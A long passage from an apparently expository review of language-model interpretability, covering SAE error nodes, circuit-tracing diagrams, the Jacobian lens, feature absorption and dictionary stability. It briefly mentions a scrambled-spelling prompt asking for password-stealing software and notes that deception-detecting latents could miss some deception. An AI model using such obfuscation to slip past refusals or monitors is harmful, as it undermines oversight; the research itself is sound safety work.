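An average over ordinary text may hide what the leftover does in a particular task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and treated every latent and every leftover vector as a node in the model's computation. They measured a node's importance by estimating how much the model's preference between two verb forms would shift if the node took its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number ("teachers" for "teacher"). They then formed the circuit from the most important nodes.

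They then measured how much of the model's performance a circuit $C$ achieves alone, which they call faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for the correct verb. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all nodes fixed this way. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

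Circuits with fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. But the small circuits included error nodes, which represent the leftover part of the activations that the features don't capture. This part held only 1–15% of the variance, yet removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the error nodes for the MLP and attention outputs did less damage, probably because each of these outputs is only one addition to the residual stream.

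Counting nodes also makes these circuits look simpler than they are, because each error node is an entire vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node isn't comparable to a neuron.

However, the model needs the latents as well as the leftover part to perform the task. Removing only a few latents from the circuits destroyed its performance, even with every error node in place.

Kutsyk and co-workers used similar sentences in Gemma 2 2B to try to find out what the residual-stream errors contribute. They first found that $F(C)$ can be enormous when the model scores the correct verb only slightly above the wrong one, because the denominator is then close to zero. When they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The lower average was still misleading, because the circuit worked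 well on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

They then set the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their average values in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important latents per layer to their normal values, in layers 18 and 19, brought it back to between 0.75 and 0.85. So most of the damage came from the model failing to compute a fairly small set of later latents, which already have directions in a dictionary.

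There are at least two explanations. The errors in earlier layers may contain information about the subject that the SAEs missed. Removing the errors may also give later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive and make them malfunction, which would make the errors look more informative than they are. Malfunction is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the model shifted towards the other verb form when the researchers replaced an error node's value with its value from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The errors therefore seem to contain something specific to the sentence. The experiment did not separate the linear part of the leftover, where Engels and colleagues expect to find missed features, from the nonlinear part.

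### A perfect match that explains nothing

Anthropic's circuit diagrams also use error nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* from transcoders. These resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the vector they are given. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these predictions for the MLPs gives a replacement model made mostly of describable parts.

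The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million latents, matched the original's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the team kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers build a *local* replacement model. They run the original and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors (which rescale the activations) and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. Then they hold all of these fixed. If $y$ is an MLP's true output and $\hat{y}$ the transcoder's prediction, the error node supplies the difference:

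$$y = \hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}).$$

The local model's activations and outputs now match the original's exactly, but they would with any dictionary, even an empty one, which would give $\hat{y} = 0$ and leave the entire output in the error nodes. These nodes influence others but receive no input, so the diagram can't show where their contents came from.

Making the same change inside both models is a better test of whether they work in the same way. One layer after such a change, its effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

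Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a diagram depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output, weighted by strength, that avoid error nodes. It equals the probability that a walk backwards from the output ends at a prompt token, if each step chooses an input with a probability proportional to its strength.

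The scores for one example prompt show how much the choice matters:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two diagrams are almost equally complete at each step, but the one from per-layer transcoders has longer paths, which have more chances to reach an error node. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. If each step back has a 78% chance of avoiding an error node, a 3.7-step path avoids them all about 40% of the time. At 80% per step, a 2.3-step path does so about 60% of the time. These rough estimates are close to the replacement scores in the table.

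A higher replacement score can therefore come from shorter paths without much better reconstruction at each step. Shorter paths may also be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer diagram contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents that the cross-layer version moved into the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model strengthens the concept gradually, the shorter diagram misrepresents it.

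The same 10-million-latent dictionary misses about 11.5% of the variance in MLP outputs, leaves 39% of the path strength to error nodes on the example prompt, and gives a different next token from the original model on half of the test prompts. These figures can't be converted into one another, because the variance figure doesn't measure how later layers use the missing part, and the path figure also depends on the number of steps in the diagram.

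Another measure is the share of prompts with a good explanation, which depends on the researchers' judgement. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's team estimated that its diagrams gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. We can't infer from this how much of the model's behaviour depends on the leftover part, because the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask the model, and even a satisfying diagram shows only part of the computation.

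Error nodes do account for some of the failures. One prompt, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, asked for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They think this is unsurprising for such an unusual prompt, but unusual prompts are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

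Other diagrams would explain little even if they had no error nodes. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the model correctly answered "B", but the diagram showed little more than a latent for tokens after "(b)" leading to that answer. The model had chosen between the options through attention, which the method holds fixed and doesn't explain.

### A small part with a large effect

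Conversely, a model can depend heavily on a component with very little variance. The clearest example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic study of Claude models. It introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the directions that make a model more likely to output a given word, immediately or later in the text.

The calculation starts from a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. This change alters the final-layer vectors at the same position and at all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the effect for very small changes. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

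$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The model's own matrix $W_U$ turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ for one token. Averaging $J_\ell$ over many contexts is meant to separate a general readiness to output "spider" from the activation's effects in one particular sentence. To read an activation, the researchers apply $J_\ell$ and then the model's own final steps, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

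They used these directions to split the model's representation of a concept in two. They took the activation just before the model responds to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best approximation from 16 lens directions captured a median of only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance, leaving about 93% in the remainder. This remainder includes plenty that an SAE could extract, so it is not the same as an SAE's leftover vector.

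In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the item's representation for that of another item, one that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping only the small lens component put the new item among the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and this effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the lens directions.

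Two details weaken the contrast. First, the researchers scaled every change to the same size, although a component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length. This enlarged the component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder, so the experiment compares how strongly the two directions act at equal size, not how much each naturally contributes. Second, the lens selects directions for their effect on words, so their influence on which word the model names is unsurprising.

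A further experiment partly answers the second objection. It used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The researchers found a direction for the intermediate concept ("spider") without using the lens, then split it into a lens component, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping in another concept's lens component produced the answer that fits the new concept in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens components at their original values. The model never says "spider" here, so the lens component affects a later step of reasoning as well as the choice of a word to report.

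*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, found the experiments on intermediate steps convincing but expected the lens to produce both misses and false positives. One reason is that each direction belongs to a single token, while many concepts take several tokens or have no word at all. Another is that an average Jacobian is a crude approximation. The reviewer expected its errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. In the first third of the model's layers, the readings are mostly noise, perhaps either because the lens fails there or because those layers contain nothing ready to put into words.

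Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. In the original, very noisy derivatives at some positions in the text corrupt the average. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, whose main effect is to discard the bad groups. It also changes how the derivatives are calculated and filters out spurious words. In the team's preliminary tests, it recovered intermediate steps more reliably than the original. Like the original, it uses one matrix per layer and represents an activation as a list of tokens.

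The large remainder also matters, but for other tasks. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on the questions with an intermediate step to nearly zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text is positive or negative.

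A component's size and importance therefore have to be measured separately. A researcher can calculate its size from the activations alone, but to find out how much it matters, they have to change it and see how a particular behaviour is affected.

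## Are the extracted features the model's own concepts?

Dictionaries trained on a language model capture some of what the model represents, and they pass several tests that random directions fail. There is much less evidence that individual latents match the model's individual features. Some wrong sets of latents have a lower training loss than the right one.

### How a latent can miss its own concept

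Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador feature never appears without the dog feature. The dog feature appears alone with probability 0.3, and both appear together with probability 0.2.

A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. Its sparsity penalty, before multiplying by the weight $\lambda$, is the expected sum of the latent values, $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$. The dictionary can lower this penalty by making the child latent, "labrador", add both its own direction and that of its parent, "dog". The encoder for "dog" then subtracts the labrador direction, so the "dog" latent's score on a labrador is $1 - 1 = 0$.

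| Input | Probability | Faithful latents | Latents after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog of another breed | 0.3 | dog = 1 | dog = 1 |
| A labrador | 0.2 | dog = 1, labrador = 1 | labrador = 1 |
| No dog | 0.5 | none | none |
| Expected penalty | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but in the cheaper one the "dog" latent is silent on labradors. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this effect absorption. They prove that if $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone, $p_{11}$ the probability of both features, and $\delta$ the share of the parent's direction that moves, the penalty is

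$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta).$$

It falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so even a partial move helps.

In the proof, the child's direction can be longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. If every direction had length 1, the "labrador" latent would need a value of 1.41 and the penalty would be 0.58, still below 0.7. The average number of active latents also falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so the incentive doesn't depend on this particular penalty.

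The proof only compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. To see what training does, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations built from four features at right angles to each other. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent was inactive whenever the child was present. The effect was weaker when 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent. In that case, the parent's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

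Chanin and colleagues then found absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using a public SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent in layer 3 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with what share of the S-tokens it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on "short", a word that the model can spell and that a probe on the same activations classifies correctly. A latent for the word "short" activates instead. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction.

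The model also relies on the "short" latent's contribution along the probe's direction. Shi and colleagues report that ablating this latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

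Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the S latent would see words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect that the latent misses some. To find the ones it misses, they would have to test other words beginning with S. This matters most for monitoring, because a latent that seems to detect deception might fail to activate on the kinds of deception for which the dictionary has a more specific latent.

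It is harder to say how common absorption is. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested. Average rates reached about 35% of the tokens that a probe classified correctly, and were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. They consider their measure conservative because it counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely. But the measure uses hand-chosen thresholds, has no estimate of false positives, and covers only first letters, which form an unusually tidy hierarchy.

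### Latents that split, combine and blend

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. In another Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with uppercase L and lowercase l. They don't regard this as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify and a user may want either level of detail.

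Splitting doesn't have to reflect finer distinctions in the model, though. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and co-workers on artificial data made of two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, which had only two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. Makelov and co-workers also found splitting in GPT-2, where a property with only two values, the order in which two names appear, was spread over at least ten latents. These latents were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and the sets had no obvious meaning.

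Latents can also combine features that the model keeps apart. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent a blue square using two of them, one for the colour and one for the shape. A larger dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but the network has no single feature for "blue square", and a reader of that dictionary wouldn't learn that the network represents blue in general.

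Dictionaries that are too small have a different problem, known as hedging, in which they blend features that tend to occur together. In the dog and labrador example, suppose there is room for only one latent, and ignore offsets and the sparsity penalty. A latent that points purely along "dog" misses the labrador direction on 20% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.2. Tilting it to two parts "dog" and one part "labrador" leaves a small error on every input with a dog, but halves the average to 0.1.

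Making the dictionary larger therefore trades one error for another. In a narrow dictionary, the parent's latent includes some of the child, and in a wide one, the child's latent may include the parent. Sparsity involves a similar trade-off: Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that dictionaries mix correlated features when too few latents are active and learn degenerate mixtures when too many are. They concluded that many common dictionaries allow too few active latents.

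It can also be hard to tell whether a latent that blends several concepts is an error. Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may merge correlated features. A dictionary that merges them too would then describe the model correctly, even though it doesn't match a list of human concepts. Finding out whether the model merges them requires evidence that doesn't come from the dictionary.

### Is there one right set of latents?

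If latents were the model's own units, dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same ones. Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2.

When the researchers added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so they must have carried information it lacked. Others made the reconstructions worse because they duplicated what a similar latent in the smaller dictionary already contributed. The cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary predicted fairly well which would happen. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 with no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these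 was a latent for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about 0.3.

This result is compatible with a canonical set, since a small dictionary could be an incomplete sample of it. The test of whether latents are atomic is stronger evidence against one. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

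The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of the latents that smaller ones find. However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and the researchers didn't test whether the model uses the parts separately. The "words starting with a capital E" part could also be there because the "Einstein" latent absorbed a first-letter feature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the large dictionary's latents can be split into parts, but weak evidence that the meta-latents can't be split further.

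Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can retrain the same SAE from different random starting values, or seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for a part of Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 latents and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in a GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in a second run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and ways of matching latents.

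In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order, so only the starting values differed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training helped only up to a point, and roughly 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

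Removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4% and 32% respectively. A user who discarded every unstable latent would mostly lose latents for word fragments and punctuation.

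The individual directions of these latents changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space each time, so the latents weren't random noise. In the same way, two people can describe every point on a sheet of paper using different pairs of axes, and neither choice is wrong. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a similar result for linear autoencoders, which have no sparsity. All of their best solutions share one subspace, and the training procedure determines the coordinates within it.

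Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could produce instability by making artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, though the plane was partly recoverable.

The match with real models is looser. The unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The difference is noticeable, but a region of some 450 to 500 dimensions is much larger than a two-dimensional plane, and knowing that a latent lies in it does little to narrow down the latent's meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

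Stability also depends on the training method. At about 60 active latents, only 0.3% of the latents in an SAE with the older sparsity penalty were unstable, but the SAE explained less of the variance than TopK did (83% compared with 89%). *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, but Shi and colleagues say that the SAEs in that study that learned only from the model's output found different features each time. They also cite work showing that one design's reported stability came from starting every run from the same directions.

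Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the latents are the model's own, because runs can share the same error. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss whatever the seed, so one would expect it to recur, and a hundred runs could all produce a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". Instability is still a good reason to doubt a latent.

### Comparisons with known features and random directions

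Researchers don't know a language model's true features, but they can create data with known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

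When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, plain TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

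This is a hard test because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap a lot. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, and with 20 features active, these overlaps add up to an error of roughly 0.4 in a reading that should be 1. But TopK succeeded in the easier setting, so the information was recoverable there. The other designs reached a respectable reconstruction score without recovering it, so a good reconstruction score on a real model can't show that the latents are right.

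Korznikov and colleagues then trained control SAEs on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One control had a decoder fixed at random values, so its directions could not change. Another had an encoder fixed at random values. A third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, which could adjust its directions but had to keep each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

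| Test | Fully trained SAE | Best control |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing means changing one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts about it alone. On tests of causal editing, a dictionary with largely random directions did almost as well as a trained one.

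The "random" directions may not be entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and training could aim that component at a real feature. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 limits the component to 0.31, but causal editing fell only to 0.68 and concept detection to 0.64, so most of the performance didn't depend on this freedom. The fixed decoders did clearly worse at reconstruction (at most 0.58) and causal editing (0.55 to 0.59). In every control, some other part of the SAE still learned from the data.

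The trained SAEs also had a small advantage. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. A dictionary with mostly random directions can score 0.87 on interpretation, so a trained dictionary's score of 0.90 is weak evidence that its directions are the model's own.

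Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random controls, and these tend to have a known right answer. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and co-workers on a transformer trained on chess transcripts. The model has to track the board to predict legal moves, and researchers can compare its latents with the actual position of every piece.

| | Coverage of board properties | Board reconstruction |
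|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries for an untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Coverage measures how well single latents classify properties of the board. Board reconstruction uses only latents that were at least 95% precise on one set of games and tests whether they predict the board in new games. The dictionaries clearly found information that exists only in the trained model, but much less than the probes did. Pieces that remain on their starting squares can inflate the board reconstruction score. In the first layer, where the model represents little about the board, dictionaries still scored 0.52, but excluding those squares lowered the score to 0.01.

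The second test uses a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Makelov and co-workers tested whether editing a few latents could have the same effect as replacing the model's activation with one from a different sentence, such as one with the names in another order. Edits using trained dictionaries came markedly closer to this effect than edits using a dictionary with random, fixed directions. This is evidence that the latents give some control over what the model computes, but it doesn't show that they are the model's own units, since the same study found name order scattered over ten or more latents.

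Reproducibility also works as a control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which hasn't learned any concepts. Many of the latents still got high interpretation scores, but the share that reappeared across seeds fell sharply.

### Features that form curves

Some features aren't single directions, though everything above assumes they are. In a study that Shi and colleagues review, Joshua Engels and co-workers found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of a layer's activation that lies in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Most of the information these two models use to answer questions about days therefore seems to lie in two dimensions.

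A simple calculation shows what a sparse dictionary does with such a shape. Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at once, and the average sum of their values is 1.27. A dictionary can instead place many latents around the circle and use only the nearest one. The sum is then never more than 1, and the share of squared length left over shrinks as the number of latents grows:

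| Latents around the circle | Left over with one active |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

The sparsest description of a circular two-dimensional feature can take dozens of latents, each covering a short arc. Each latent could have an accurate label, such as "around the middle of the week", but none of the labels would mention a circle. A reader would have to notice that the latents belong together and work out how they are arranged.

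Real dictionaries appear to do something similar. Bhalla and co-workers tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, as Shi and colleagues describe. The variance explained kept rising as the researchers allowed more latents for each shape, and it levelled off only when the latents far outnumbered the shape's dimensions. Individual latents responded most strongly at one point on the shape and less on either side. In most dictionaries, some of the latents for calendar years responded to the decade and others to the final digit. Wes Gurnee and co-workers' study of a counting task is the clearest sign that models compute with such shapes. The model they studied represents a character count as a position on a curve and manipulates the curve as a whole, while the dictionary breaks the curve into separate latents for different ranges.

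To reconstruct a shape that has been split across several latents, researchers need a way to tell which latents belong to it. In Bhalla and co-workers' tests, statistics on which latents are active together separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures. The more obvious method, comparing the latents' directions, did not.

The evidence for curved features also has gaps. GPT-2 has clean circles for days and months but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a circle doesn't prove that the model uses it. Prieto and co-workers also produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a smaller space. A circle of months might therefore be twelve ordinary features that overlap with their neighbours, in which case twelve latents would describe the months correctly.

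### Can the features be real if the latents are wrong?

Defenders of dictionary methods have responded partly by building better dictionaries. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains "dog" but not "labrador", and 20% of inputs include a labrador. A "dog" latent that fires on every dog leaves out one direction on those inputs, for an average squared error of 0.2. An absorbed "dog" latent does not fire on them, so it leaves out both directions and the error doubles to 0.4. Absorption also reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.2 times the penalty's weight, but this is less than the added error as long as the weight is below 1.

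The Matryoshka design seems to work in practice. Shi and colleagues report results from SAEBench, a benchmark that compares more than 200 dictionaries. Among dictionaries with 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design came first on five of eight measures. Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in every other design.

Matryoshka SAEs don't solve the whole problem, however. The smallest group is itself a narrow dictionary, so blending some "labrador" into "dog" would lower its error, as in the hedging example. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test with equally common features, the Matryoshka design recovered just one feature, or 0.03% of them. That test had no hierarchies, though, so it didn't measure the design's main strength. Shi and colleagues also note that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding a hierarchy in the dictionary is no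 evidence that the model has one.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to improve stability instead. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The resulting latents depend less on chance, but this requires training several dictionaries to get one.

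Other researchers expect less of these dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This advice is sensible for finding candidate concepts or sorting data. It helps less with a claim such as "the model has a concept of deception, and it is inactive here", which depends on the latent being the right unit. Groups of latents could be treated as the units instead, but Korznikov and colleagues point out that the main uses of SAEs involve labelling and steering latents one at a time.

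The strongest reply separates the features from the tool that estimates them. As Shi and colleagues argue, absorption happens even with two features at right angles, where there is no superposition, so it is evidence of a flaw in the training objective and not of how the model stores its features. The probe results support this. In chess, probes detected nearly all the board properties that the dictionaries captured only in part, and a probe correctly classified "short" as starting with S when the S latent did not activate. In both cases the model represented the property, but the dictionary failed to capture it properly. However, researchers had to name those properties before they could train the probes. A dictionary is attractive mainly because it can turn up concepts nobody has thought to look for, and for those there is no probe to check the latent against.

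## Are neurons or weights easier to understand than extracted features?

Two recent proposals don't use a dictionary of latents. One returns to the model's own neurons, which many researchers had abandoned as too tangled to study, and the other splits the weights into simple pieces. Both aim to explain the network itself instead of an approximation of its activations.

Both also come mainly from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work on neurons. Goodfire benefits if people believe that models can be understood, so tests by outsiders are especially valuable.

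### Were the neurons ever tangled?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a "working hypothesis". He argues that researchers, including himself, misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. Much of that evidence came from Inception v1, the image-recognition network with the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his new interpretation, the neuron responds to a V shape that both share, according to the Newsroom America article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

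In a classic example from 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The last layer of Inception v1 had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. The essay attributes this to faults in the architecture that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look less interpretable than they were. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones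 had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific cars. Superposition would predict that small networks pack unrelated things together, but he didn't find this.

If a better architecture alone makes the neurons in the last layer easier to interpret, a shortage of neurons can't have been what made them hard to interpret. This counts against superposition as the explanation for this network. But one would most expect to find human concepts in the last layer of an image classifier, because it feeds directly into categories that people chose and named. A language model has no comparable list of concepts as its training targets.

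Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that, and so on. In the essay's example, a neuron for the letters "iy" also came to respond to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. The triggers "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated to someone who hadn't watched the neuron during training and seen how one led to the other.

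This explains why the two triggers share a neuron, which calling the neuron an arbitrary mixture would not do. It helps less with turning the neuron into a concept. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict "do it yourself", so a useful description still has to list the triggers.

### How legible are neurons in language models?

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

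These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron detects text about the Titanic, but its weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines, so counting only strong activations makes the neuron look more specialized. The auditing tool sometimes made it look less specialized than it was. The tool was given only the preceding text, so it counted some activations as unrelated when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise.

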